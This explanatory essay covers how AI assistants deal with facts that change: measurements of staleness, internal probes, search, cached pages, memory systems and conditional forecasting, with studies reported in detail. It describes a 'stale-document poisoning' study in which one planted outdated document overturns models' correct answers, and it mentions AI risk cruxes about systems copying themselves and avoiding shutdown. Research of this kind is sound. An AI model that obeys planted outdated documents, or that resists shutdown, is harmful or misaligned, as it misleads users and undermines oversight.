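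The pattern is plausible, but the data make facts seem to change faster than they do. On Wikipedia, Karhade counted a sufficiently different wording as a change, and the opening sentences of articles lasted a median of 43 days. Editors had often rephrased them when nothing in the world had changed. The rate of change can also fall with age because a group mixes fast-changing and slow-changing facts. The fast-changing ones drop out early, so the remaining facts look increasingly stable, even if each fact changes at a constant rate. Either way, a fact that has stood for ten years should get a later expiry date than a new one from the same group, unless a scheduled event is about to end it.

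How quickly a fact changes can also depend on what is happening at the time. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) gives the example of the leader of the Olympic medal table, which can change within hours during the Games but doesn't change between them. The paper classes 1,121 of the 4,031 questions in its dataset as having answers whose rate of change varies with context. For these questions, a model needs the date and the circumstances as well as the kind of fact.

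### Sorting questions into stable and changeable ones

A simpler task is to decide whether the answer to a question can change at all. For *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) collected questions people had asked an AI chat assistant and had linguists label each one as evergreen (the answer is stable) or mutable (the answer can change). Because most of the real questions were mutable, they added 1,449 artificial evergreen ones. The dataset, EverGreenQA, has 4,757 questions in seven languages.

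They showed 12 language models ten examples, then asked for a yes-or-no judgment on each test question. They compared the models with their own small classifier, trained on 3,487 of the questions. The scores below are weighted F1, averaged over the seven languages. Weighted F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many questions of each type a method finds with how often its labels are right.

| Method | Weighted F1 |
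|---|---|
| Small trained classifier | 0.906 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.875 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.874 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.807 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.674 |
| Random guessing | 0.637 |
| Phi-3 medium (128k) | 0.366 |

The good models can clearly do this when asked. The classifier is only slightly better, and it had the advantage of learning the linguists' conventions from thousands of examples, while the models were given ten. All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

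The classifier's mistakes show where the task is hard. It labeled "Which tea is the healthiest?" as having a permanent answer and "What is the oldest currency?" as having a changeable one. It also labeled the number of books Stephen King has written as fixed. Whether such a number can change depends on whether the author is still alive, which the classifier cannot look up. It labeled stable questions as changeable about twice as often as the reverse. For an assistant, this mistake is less harmful because it leads only to an unnecessary check.

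A yes-or-no label for whether a fact can change doesn't show how soon it might, because exchange rates and the heights of the tallest buildings would both be labeled "yes". Piryani and colleagues therefore use 12 classes, from "within an hour" to "never". Six open models, given no examples, chose the exact class for 29% to 40% of questions and came within one class for 60% to 76%. Being one class off can mean a few months instead of a year, which would matter to someone renewing a contract but perhaps not to someone settling an argument.

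The correct labels behind these scores came from another model, Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers asked it to label each question 13 times and used the most common answer. When six graduate students checked a sample of 240 questions, the labels matched human judgment 76% of the time. The test therefore measures agreement with one model's estimates of how quickly things change, and nobody compared the labels with how long the answers actually stayed correct. Developers would need those real durations to reward a model for giving a good expiry date.

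### Why confidence does not reveal an outdated fact

A model's confidence reflects the text it learned from, so it doesn't fall when a fact changes after the training cutoff. If thousands of pages name the same prime minister and none names a successor, the model will probably be confident in that name, even if a later election has changed the answer. Developers therefore can't catch outdated facts just by adding a warning whenever confidence is low.

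A model might still be less confident about the kinds of fact that tend to change, since its training text contains both older and newer answers. Pletenev and colleagues measured the uncertainty of 11 models on 200 stable and 200 changeable questions, using perplexity and the average spread of probability over possible next words. These measures correlated only weakly with changeability, at between 0.17 and 0.35. The models' stated judgments were much more informative.

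GPT-4o's use of web search supports the same conclusion. The researchers asked it these 400 questions and recorded whether it searched the web. Its decisions to search had a correlation of at least 0.66 with changeability, whether measured by the linguists' labels or by the classifier, and no more than 0.36 with any measure of uncertainty. GPT-4o's decision to search seems to depend more on the type of question than on how unsure a model is of the answer.

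In *Temporal Conflicts in LLMs*, Dey, Ounis and colleagues (2026) got opposite results from two datasets. On the first, MULAN, all seven models gave lower probabilities to their answers about changeable facts than to those about permanent ones. For instance, Llama 2 Chat averaged 0.62 on changeable facts and 0.76 on facts with a single permanent answer. But it also got more of the changeable ones wrong, so it may just have known less about them. On the other dataset, DYNAMICQA, four models were all slightly more confident about the changeable facts.

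The MULAN result is probably the better guide. DYNAMICQA classifies facts as changeable by counting Wikipedia edits, and over half of its "changeable" facts had only two edits, one more than the stable facts. Some of those edits may be corrections or synonyms rather than changes in the fact itself. Even so, lower confidence across a whole category that changes often, such as football coaches, would not help much when the reader wants to know about one coach.

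### A signal inside the model

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested whether models carry a better signal internally. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or part of a word. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If a probe can predict something from that sum, the hidden state must contain the information in a fairly accessible form.

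The researchers used dated records from Wikidata to write 3,511 questions about 1,342 facts of four kinds: heads of government, head coaches, company or organisation chairs, and owners. They labelled a fact as drifted if the recorded answer had changed between the model's cutoff and April 2026. For six models, they trained a probe to predict this label from the hidden state at the start of the model's answer. They trained on 80% of the facts and tested on the rest, keeping all questions about a fact in the same set so that the probe could not succeed by memorising the fact.

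Each method's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen fact that has changed above a randomly chosen one that hasn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93, depending on the model. Methods based on confidence, consistency or signs of correctness averaged between 0.49 and 0.56.

Models sometimes named someone who had left a role before their training cutoff, when the role had changed hands again since. In these cases, a model's uncertainty was often no higher than for a correct answer. Flagging the most uncertain fifth of answers would have missed 55% of these cases, and in 31% of them the model was more certain than for its typical correct answer. Asking several times doesn't help either, because the model tends to give the same outdated name each time.

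#### What the probe might be picking up

A probe could score well using only the year in the question, because questions about 2025 are more likely than questions about 2015 to concern a fact that has changed since the cutoff. Elbadry and colleagues therefore restricted training and testing to years after each model's cutoff. Without this control, the scores were between 0.94 and 0.98. In a further test on five of the models, they removed words referring to time from the questions, and the probe kept 91% of its advantage over guessing.

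The probe might also have learned only that some roles change hands more often than others. To check, the researchers compared it with a formula that uses no information from the model:

chance of change = 1 − exp(−ρ × years since cutoff)

Here ρ is the number of changes per year before the cutoff. The calculation is equivalent to the earlier half-life calculation, with ρ equal to 0.693 divided by the half-life. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, this calculation scored 0.709, better than every confidence-based method. The probe scored 0.905 on the same facts, so it must have used something besides the historical rate.

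It is less clear that this signal is specific to what each model knows. Elbadry and colleagues asked two models the same questions about facts that had changed between their cutoffs, so that only the older model was out of date. The probe for the older model gave the higher score in at least 97.5% of cases, which they read as evidence that the signal depends on the model. But each model had its own probe, trained on labels that already reflected that model's cutoff, so some of the difference could come from the probes.

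If a fact changed after the training text ended, the probe presumably picks up signs that a change was likely, such as a long tenure or an announced departure, since it can't detect the change itself. This would fit with its better performance on well-documented facts. It scored 0.945 on the quarter of facts with the most dated mentions in a large sample of web text, and 0.782 on the quarter with the fewest.

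#### Choosing what to check

Such a probe is useful for deciding which answers to look up. In a simulation, Elbadry and colleagues let each method send 20% of the questions to a database that always returned the right answer.

| Method of choosing questions | Outdated facts caught |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on drifted facts | 63% |
| Past rate of change | 49% |
| Uncertainty about the first word of the answer | 45% |
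| Probe trained on correctness | 29% |
| Random choice | 20% |

The probe's lead over the past rate of change is useful but not very large, and the probe still missed 37% of the outdated facts. Choosing questions with the probe raised overall accuracy to 76.5%, compared with 73.0% for choosing them by uncertainty and 71.7% for choosing them at random. The 45% for uncertainty is surprisingly high for a method that scored only 0.53 at detecting drifted facts, and the paper does not explain why.

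All six models are small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and their cutoffs run from September 2022 to June 2024. Nobody has shown that the result holds for the much larger models behind current assistants. The four kinds of fact are also unusually tidy, with one holder at a time and recorded start and end dates. When the data was extended to 18 kinds, the probe scored an average of 0.821 on a kind it had not trained on. It scored 0.785 when trained on the original four and tested on the other 14. The probe has not been tested on laws, prices, software or medical guidelines.

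Uncertainty about the cutoff lowered the score only a little. When the cutoff was known only to within a year either way, the researchers discarded the training facts whose labels were in doubt, and the score on the 18 kinds of fact fell from 0.882 to 0.840.

Getting labels to train the probe is a harder problem. A developer needs examples of facts that changed after the model's cutoff, and a newly released model has only a few months of them. Elbadry and colleagues split their data by fact rather than by date, so they did not test whether a probe trained on the first few months of changes would recognise later ones. An outside company would also need access to the model's hidden states, which developers of closed models do not usually provide.

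The probe ranks answers by how likely they are to be out of date already, which can help an assistant decide what to look up before replying. It doesn't give a date for the change, so for an answer that someone will save and use in February, the assistant still needs an estimate of how long the fact will last and a calendar of events that could change it.

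## Do web search and saved memory remove the problem?

Most assistants can now search the web, and some keep notes about their users between conversations. Search makes it unnecessary to give many facts an expiry date. If an assistant can look up who coaches a football club, it hardly matters that its training text ended in April.

*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, on 225 facts that had changed after February 16, 2026, such as players' clubs, company revenues and clauses on drug labels. Each claim contained either the old value or the new one, and Luna had to say whether it was accurate. Excluding the claims it said it could not verify, Luna was right 55.7% of the time from memory, little better than a coin toss, and 97.5% of the time with search.

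Search removes most of the problem for published facts, provided the assistant uses it. Luna searched every time in this test, but every prompt included the date. An assistant may not search if it mistakes a changeable fact for a permanent one.

### Old pages and old copies

Searching doesn't guarantee a current answer. In a test dated August 8, 2026, Luna had to check whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. It ran one search and opened none of the 18 results. It then confirmed the claim, citing an old article on PayPal's own site, although Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1.

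Luna answered 53.6% of the prompts from the short extracts in the search results, without opening a page. To see whether this causes errors, Walters and colleagues gave another model, Gemma 4 31B, 50 claims that named an athlete's former club. Gemma accepted 14 of them when it had to find the right page among search results, and it opened no pages in those 14 cases. It accepted none when the same page was already in the prompt.

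The page an assistant reads may also be an old copy. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put pages on their own servers, asked AI search services about them, changed the pages and asked again. OpenAI's service reused its stored copy for about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated answers for a day or more. The researchers also asked for publicly available numbers that change every few seconds or minutes. Google's answers were almost always current, but OpenAI's were typically about an hour behind, xAI's eight hours and Anthropic's eleven.

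An eleven-hour-old copy of a page matters little for a weekly mortgage average. It could matter on the afternoon of December 9, when an assistant might describe the Federal Reserve's decision from a page it stored that morning. The answer wouldn't show the copy's age, although Anthropic's fetch tool reports the retrieval time to developers, who could pass it on to users.

### Medical guidelines

Search helps less when the answer is buried in a long document. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduces TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between two versions of a clinical guideline. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other wrong answers and "I do not know". The table shows what models chose without search, leaving out answers that were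 wrong in some other way or invalid.

| Model | Current | Outdated | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71% | 15% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 8% | 37% |
| MedGemma 27B | 54% | 16% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 25% | 6% |

The models chose outdated recommendations even though the questions named the guideline and its year. Patients would rarely give that much detail. GPT-4o chose outdated advice half as often as GPT-5 but declined to answer far more often.

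When Guan and colleagues changed the year in the question to that of the older guideline, the models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on the current one. This matters to a doctor trying to understand why a colleague chose a treatment in 2022. It suggests, too, that models are poor at identifying when the advice changed. The researchers also asked models whether they agreed with the old and new recommendations as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old recommendation to the new one at about the right year in fewer than 4% of cases.

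They then gave GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 access to two sets of biomedical search tools, ToolUniverse and Biomni. The starting scores below are higher than those in the first table, apparently because they exclude invalid and "I do not know" answers.

| Model and tools | Current guideline | Earlier guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |
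| GPT-4.1 alone | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |

The largest gain on current guidelines is under six points, compared with 42 for Luna's claim checks. These models are older, which may explain part of the difference, but the kind of fact probably matters too. Walters and colleagues found that search extracts contained the current answer for 90% of the financial facts but only 8% of the drug-label facts.

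Guan and colleagues blame wrong answers on conflicts between retrieved documents. In their example, a model found the right guideline on follow-up after treatment for a gastrointestinal tumour, along with several other sources, and still answered wrongly. But the search record they print shows only the guideline's abstract, which contains no recommendation about follow-up, so the model may never have seen the answer.

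### How one old document overturns a right answer

Retrieval can also make a model wrong when it would have been right from memory. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy in which an official source had replaced one answer with another. The US Supreme Court made a well-known reversal of this kind in 2024 when it overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts had deferred to federal agencies for four decades.

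Researchers took questions that a model answered correctly on its own and added one outdated document to the prompt. When the prompt didn't tell the models to trust the document, the document overturned 30% of Llama 3.1's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5's. When the prompt told them to follow it, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. These comparisons use only about 50 questions per model. In a stress test of GPT-5.5, a stronger model, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers the model had got right.

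The models followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials, so they can use what they retrieve, but they are poor at judging whether it still applies. To test this separately, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 of the reversals and gave four models the same old document twice, once with the question dated before the rule changed and once with it dated after. Changing the date alone made little difference. When the prompt also included the date the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The two smaller models improved less.

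This is good evidence that a stated end date helps a model that later reads the text, as well as a person. But this was an easy version of the task, because the models had only two answers to choose from and the researchers already knew when each rule had ended. An assistant writing today usually knows only when someone should check again.

### Two kinds of time in a saved memory

An assistant's saved notes can go out of date, just as web pages can. *Supersede* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now run background processes that rewrite a user's stored memory to keep it current. In OpenAI's own test of updating outdated context, its system succeeded 75.1% of the time, up from 9.4% in 2024. Google warns in its documentation that updates to a user's profile in Gemini can lag by days.

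To avoid confusion in such notes, a system needs to store two time periods for each fact. Valid time is when the fact was true in the world, and recorded time is when the system treated it as current. Database designers have long stored both.

Suppose our house buyer tells the assistant on December 7 that the lender needs some documents by January 8. On December 14 the lender changes the deadline to January 4, but the letter takes four days to arrive, so the buyer doesn't tell the assistant until December 18.

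| Deadline | Valid time | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| January 8 | December 7 to December 14 | December 7 to December 18 |
| January 4 | From December 14 | From December 18 |

If the buyer asks on December 16, the assistant will answer January 8. That matches its records but has been wrong for two days, and organising the notes differently would not have prevented the error. Recording both when the deadline changed and when the assistant learned of the change does let it explain the error afterwards. If asked in January, it should be able to say that the deadline on December 16 was January 4, but that it told the buyer January 8. It could also warn the buyer that any advice it gave between December 14 and 18 may have relied on the wrong date.

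### Retiring facts that have been replaced

Once the assistant receives the new deadline, it has to stop using the old one. Many memory systems store each statement and retrieve those most similar to the question. "The deadline is January 8" and "the deadline is January 4" match the buyer's question equally well, so the system may retrieve both and the model may use the wrong one.

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes a fix called MemStrata, which Yadav's company makes. MemStrata splits each statement into a subject, a relation and a value, such as "loan documents", "are due on" and "January 8". When a new statement has the same subject and relation but a different value, the system marks the old one as ended and stops retrieving it, but keeps it in the records as history.

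The rule needs this structure because similarity scores don't distinguish contradictions from duplicates. On a scale where 1 means identical, contradictory statements in Yadav's sample averaged 0.81 similarity to the original, and duplicates averaged 0.80. This can happen because changing one number in a sentence alters it less than rewording it does.

Yadav tested MemStrata on 90 invented changes to software, such as a renamed function or a new version number. When a small model had to answer, it gave the old value in 15–40% of cases with ordinary retrieval, depending on the type of change, and in 0–3% with MemStrata. Yadav (2026) then repeated the test in *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories*, using real fixes from the code-hosting site GitHub. The model gave the old value 36–38% of the time with ordinary retrieval and almost never with MemStrata. When the model could decline to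 answer, its accuracy was 91% with MemStrata and 57–59% without it.

These results show that the rule works when the system can parse the facts. Of 707 real fixes, Yadav kept the 130 that changed a single value and that MemStrata's software could split up correctly. On messier text, the software could do this only about 44% of the time.

Deng and Sinchaisri (2026) independently tested the same kind of rule in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, and their results show why parsing matters. On artificial messages with a fixed list of topics, none of 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value when the system retired replaced facts, compared with 70.3% when it didn't. But on 32 questions from a public collection of long conversations, the best methods recognised only twice that a new statement updated an old one, so the rule almost never took effect.

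Matching new information to old entries too readily is also risky. If a system mistakes a new meeting room for a new meeting time, it retires a time that is still correct, and the user gets no sign that anything is missing. If the system fails to recognise a real update, the store at least still holds the current value beside the old one.

### What installed memory systems do

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured how three memory systems that developers can install, Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem, handle such changes. Each system received dated facts from Wikidata in order, such as a cyclist's successive teams, and then questions about the current value for 150 of them. The table shows how often the first memory that the system returned contained only the current value, and how often a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered correctly using the first five memories.

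| System | First memory current | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain similarity search | 46% | 57% |
| Mem0, older version | 57% | 72% |
| Mem0, newer version | 48% | 63% |
| Graphiti as installed | 35% | 59% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | 83% | 89% |
| LangMem run by Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | 83% |
| LangMem run by GLM-4.6 | 15% | 61% |
| Murshed's matching rule | 100% | 100% |

The systems fail for different reasons. The newer Mem0 dropped the step that compared incoming facts with stored ones. Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as ended, but its default search doesn't use those marks. When run with GLM-4.6, LangMem merged old and new values into a single history. Murshed's rule got a perfect score partly because the sentences were tidy and always gave the person's full name. With shortened names, its score fell to 92%.

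Showing the model the date of each fact is a much simpler fix. In a larger test, Murshed kept every version of every fact, and the small model answered 33% of questions correctly. When the prompt showed the year beside each fact, it answered 98% correctly, the same as when the system had removed the old versions. The model could see both versions and pick the later one. Ahmed and colleagues found that dates alone hardly help, but their model saw a single old document and would have had to work out that something had replaced it. Showing dates therefore doesn't reveal an update that never reached the notes.

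The test covered only three systems and 150 facts, and nobody has run it on the memory built into ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Still, a developer can't assume that a memory system with an update feature is using it.

### Saved answers and forecasts

Search and memory improve an answer when the assistant writes it. If the buyer reopens the December 5 reply two months later, even a mortgage rate found by searching will be out of date, because Freddie Mac will have published about nine newer averages. The assistant should therefore still include an expiry date in the reply, counted from the date of the source it found.

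Web search can't find the outcome of a forecast, because the event hasn't happened yet. A search on December 5 can find the current average rate and Fannie Mae's latest forecast, but not the rate for the end of March. An assistant that repeats Fannie Mae's figure also relies on the assumptions behind it, including any that are unstated.

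## Which assumptions behind a forecast are worth stating?

A forecast depends on far more assumptions than an assistant could list. For example, a forecast of mortgage rates in March assumes that oil will stay expensive, that the government will keep publishing inflation reports and that the Federal Reserve will still exist. Only the first is worth stating. An assistant can identify such assumptions with a short calculation, though the result is only as reliable as the probabilities it uses.

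### What a single probability hides

Suppose the house buyer asks whether the purchase will go through by the end of February, and the assistant answers 60%. The buyer has to sell an old house first, and the assistant puts the chance of that at 80%. If the old house sells in time, it gives the purchase a 70% chance, and if not, 20%. As in the earlier mortgage answer, the overall forecast is the weighted average of the two cases, a rule called the law of total probability:

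0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.60

Someone who hears only "60%" doesn't learn that the forecast should soon change to either 70% or 20%, once the buyer knows whether the old house has sold.

Other assumptions hardly affect the forecast. There might be a 50% chance that the lender's appraiser visits before Christmas, with the forecast at 62% if so and 58% if not. That also averages to 60%, but the buyer would gain almost nothing from watching for the visit.

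To compare the two, the assistant can square the change in the forecast in each case and take the weighted average. For the sale of the old house, this gives

0.80 × (0.70 − 0.60)² + 0.20 × (0.20 − 0.60)² = 0.04

and for the appraiser's visit it gives 0.0004, a hundredth as much.

The squared change equals the expected improvement in the Brier score. A forecaster who believes and reports 60% expects a score of 0.24. After learning whether the old house has sold, the same forecaster expects 0.21 in the good case and 0.16 in the bad one, or 0.20 on average, an improvement of 0.04. This is one measure of the value of information, which is how much learning the answer to one question should improve the forecast on another.

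The calculation also has a shorter form. If *q* is the chance that the assumption holds, and *a* and *b* are the forecasts if it holds and if it fails, then

value = *q*(1 − *q*) × (*a* − *b*)²

The first part is close to zero when the assumption is almost certain to hold or almost certain to fail, and the second is close to zero when the assumption makes little difference to the forecast. The table also includes a third assumption, that the lender won't withdraw its offer. This assumption is very likely to hold, though it would matter a great deal if it failed.

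| Assumption | Chance it holds | Forecast if it holds | Forecast if it fails | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old house sells in time | 80% | 70% | 20% | 0.04 |
| The lender keeps its offer open | 99% | 60.5% | 10% | 0.0025 |
| The appraiser visits before Christmas | 50% | 62% | 58% | 0.0004 |

An assistant should therefore state the few assumptions that could fail and would matter if they did. Even learning whether a well-chosen assumption holds may leave most of the uncertainty in place. In the earlier mortgage answer, the inflation report would cut the forecast from 70% to 45%. The expected Brier score of a 70% forecast is 0.21, and the report would reduce it by roughly 0.015, or about 7%.

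### Why a few assumptions are enough

Assumptions often overlap, so the value of stating several isn't the sum of their separate values. If the price of oil affects mortgage rates only through inflation, a reader who already knows the inflation figure learns nothing more about mortgage rates from the oil price. To account fully for overlaps, the assistant would need a forecast for every combination of assumptions holding and failing, which means four forecasts for two assumptions and 32 for five.

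The calculation can also miss an important assumption, because it uses the assistant's own probabilities. If the assistant is 99% sure of an assumption that really has a 20% chance of being false, it will greatly underestimate the assumption's importance and probably leave it out.

It helps to state assumptions broadly enough to cover causes nobody has thought of. In September 2025, a mortgage forecaster would probably have considered a war with Iran too unlikely to mention, but could have stated the assumption that inflation would stay below 3%. That covers a war, a new tariff, a failed harvest and any other cause of rising prices.

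### Asking experts what would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find valuable conditions for the much harder question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes interviews with 21 experts on AI and related risks and with three superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record. A conditional tree starts with a forecast on the main question and branches on whether each of a series of events happens, with a new forecast on each branch.

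In interviews of about an hour, participants named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their forecast. The researchers turned these into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick forecasts to help choose a shorter list for a fuller survey. For each question on that list, the superforecasters estimated how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

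McCaslin and colleagues didn't use the squared change to calculate the value of information. With *U* for extinction and *c* for the event, their formula is

value = P(*c*) × KL(P(*U* | *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × KL(P(*U* | not *c*), P(*U*))

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *r*:

KL(*p*, *r*) = *p* log(*p*/*r*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*))

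In the house example, this formula also makes the sale about a hundred times as valuable as the appraiser's visit. It differs from the squared change mainly when probabilities are very small, because it depends on ratios. With logarithms to base 2, a rise from 0.1% to 10% scores 0.53, while a rise of the same number of percentage points from 50% to 59.9% scores only 0.03. The formula therefore suits questions about extinction, where most of the superforecasters' probabilities were far below 1%.

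The table shows some of the superforecasters' average answers. The last column gives each question's value as a share of the maximum, which is the value of being told for certain whether extinction will happen.

| Event | Chance of the event | Risk of extinction multiplied by | Share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050 and the response is ineffective | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
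| AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
| Experts judge by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will soon be practical to make | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% |
| AI passes a well-known version of the Turing test by 2030 | 43% | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| AI buys over $1 million of goods a year by itself by 2030 | 35% | 1.0 | 0.02% |

The Turing test question was among the most popular questions about AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Yes and no are about equally likely, but either answer would barely change these forecasters' minds. McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 questions from the interviews with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, another platform. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. Among later questions, they were eleven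 times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Some advantage was expected, since nobody wrote the platform questions to shed light on extinction. The larger weakness is that the ratio depends on eight people, all of whom thought extinction very unlikely. One of them accounts for most of the score in the table's second row. That person gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which scores 25% of the maximum. The other seven averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. If the formula squared the changes, the same person's answer would score only 5% of the maximum, so the ranking also depends on the formula. Still, a separate group of experts who were more worried about AI also put this question first among those for 2030.

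The interviewers noticed that people tended to propose dramatic but unlikely events rather than likelier, less dramatic ones. An assistant trained on people's writing may well do the same. The formula lowers the score of a very improbable trigger, even a striking one, and the question writers sometimes loosened a question's conditions to make the event more likely.

These scores also depend on people's predictions of their own reactions. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring how far betting-market prices move when an event is settled. By that standard, leading models' suggestions only narrowly beat a baseline with random dates. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) found that the issues a model names in advance have little relation to those its forecasts depend on.

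### Conditions for readers who disagree

How useful a condition is also depends on the reader. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) describes an eight-week discussion among 22 people about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Eleven were experts in the field who were concerned about the risk, and the other eleven, nine superforecasters and two experts, were sceptical. Together they looked for cruxes, which in this study meant questions that would mostly be settled by 2030 and would change each group's forecast the most.

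The discussion changed the forecasts little. The concerned group's median went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by about 1.2 of its 22.7 percentage points, or roughly 5%.

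Large gains are unlikely when people disagree this much, so a small gain over eight weeks is not surprising. The institute points out that if a single question could settle most of the disagreement, the two groups would already disagree less. The law of total probability sets a similar limit on each person. A person's forecast today must equal the average of the forecasts they expect to hold later, so nobody can coherently expect the evidence to move them in a particular direction.

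The groups mostly had different cruxes. The concerned group's tended to be about AI safety research, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects, though often discussed, were weak cruxes for both. An assistant that lists only the events that would change its own forecast may therefore miss those that matter to a reader with a different view. If the buyer has said that a recession is coming, the assistant should explain how a recession would change its forecast, even if it thinks one is unlikely.

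### "If it happens" and "if we make it happen"

A conditional forecast can estimate how likely an outcome is in cases where some event happens, or how likely the outcome would be if someone made the event happen. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels of it are less likely to die soon, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Learning that a stranger has a high level is therefore a reason to lower your estimate of their risk of death, even if you believe that taking vitamin D doesn't help people live longer.

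An invented example in Potash (2026, *Latent Coherence*) shows how much the two forecasts can differ. A laboratory tests 500 batteries from an older and a newer production line. Technicians choose whether to charge each battery slowly or fast, and the laboratory counts how many keep more than 80% of their capacity. The production line is the only thing that affects both the technicians' choice and the result.

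| | Slow charging | Fast charging |
|---|---|---|
| Older line | 22 of 108 (20%) | 20 of 113 (18%) |
| Newer line | 182 of 233 (78%) | 31 of 46 (67%) |
| All batteries, as observed | 204 of 341 (60%) | 51 of 159 (32%) |
| If every battery were charged this way | 53% | 45% |

A battery that someone has charged slowly has a 60% chance of lasting well. If the laboratory charged a randomly chosen battery slowly, the chance would be only 53%. The difference arises because technicians used slow charging mostly on batteries from the newer line, which last longer anyway. To remove that effect, Potash weights the success rate for each line by its share of all 500 batteries:

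0.442 × 0.204 + 0.558 × 0.781 = 0.526

The same calculation raises the figure for fast charging from 32% to 45%. Slow charging adds about seven percentage points, though it seems to add 28.

The two readings can even move a forecast in opposite directions. In the conditional trees study, experts thought extinction about twice as likely if AI systems shut many people out of voting or banking. A reader of the summary asked why, since such a shock might push governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that very few experts had answered the question, and that participants in its other study expected less risk after escalating disasters, largely for the reason the reader gave. A disaster is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also cause people to make AI safer. A realistic government drill might prompt the same safety work without being evidence that AI is dangerous.

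Most revision triggers need the first kind of forecast. If the Federal Reserve unexpectedly cut rates on December 9, the cut would partly be a sign that officials were worried about the economy, and the assistant's forecast for the house buyer should take that into account. An official deciding whether to cut rates needs the second kind, because making the cut wouldn't weaken the economy.

The buyer also needs the second kind for their own choices. Suppose that people who get quotes from five lenders pay lower mortgage rates than those who get one. Some of them may pay less only because they have better credit. If the assistant says "if you get five quotes, you will probably pay half a point less", the buyer will take that as a claim about the effect of shopping around. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the instructions for a commercial forecasting tool, sends users to a different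 function when the condition is something they control.

Current models can make this distinction when they have all the data. Potash gave seven models the counts for five sets of batteries and asked for the chance of success if the laboratory imposed one kind of charging. Nearly every answer was consistent with the model's own figures for the two production lines. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each made one mistake, giving the observed rate instead. This task is much easier than spotting an unmentioned cause, such as good credit, in a question about everyday life.

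### Do models' conditional forecasts add up?

An answer that includes an assumption contains up to four probabilities: the overall forecast, the chance that the assumption holds, the forecast if it holds, and the forecast if it fails. If these probabilities break the law of total probability, the reader cannot tell which to trust.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models with ten rules of this kind. They asked each model related questions separately and checked whether the answers were consistent. A set of answers failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The table shows the results of three of the checks for o1-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. The last column shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with worse Brier scores across all the models tested.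 In each pair of figures, the first is for questions from forecasting platforms and the second is for questions written from news articles.

| Rule | Failed by o1-mini | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, is the chance of both | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| The overall forecast is the weighted average of the conditional ones | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

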